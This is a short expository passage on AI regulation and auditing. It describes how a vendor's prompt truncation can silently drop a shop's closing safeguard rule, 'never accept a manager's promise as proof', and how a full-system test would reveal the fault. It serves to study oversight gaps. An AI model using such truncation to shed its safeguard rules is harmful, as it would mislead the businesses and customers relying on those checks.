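*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that even when every supplier discloses everything about its own part, an auditor can miss a risk that arises from how the parts work together. Suppose the vendor's service cuts off the end of any prompt above a certain length, and the shop's prompt ends with the rule "never accept a manager's promise as proof". If a long policy passage in the middle pushes the prompt over the limit, the service removes the rule. The vendor's documents describe the cut correctly and the shop's documents contain the rule, so an auditor who checked each set separately might find nothing wrong. To find the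 fault, the auditor would have to run a long conversation through the whole system and compare the prompt the shop sent with the one the model received.
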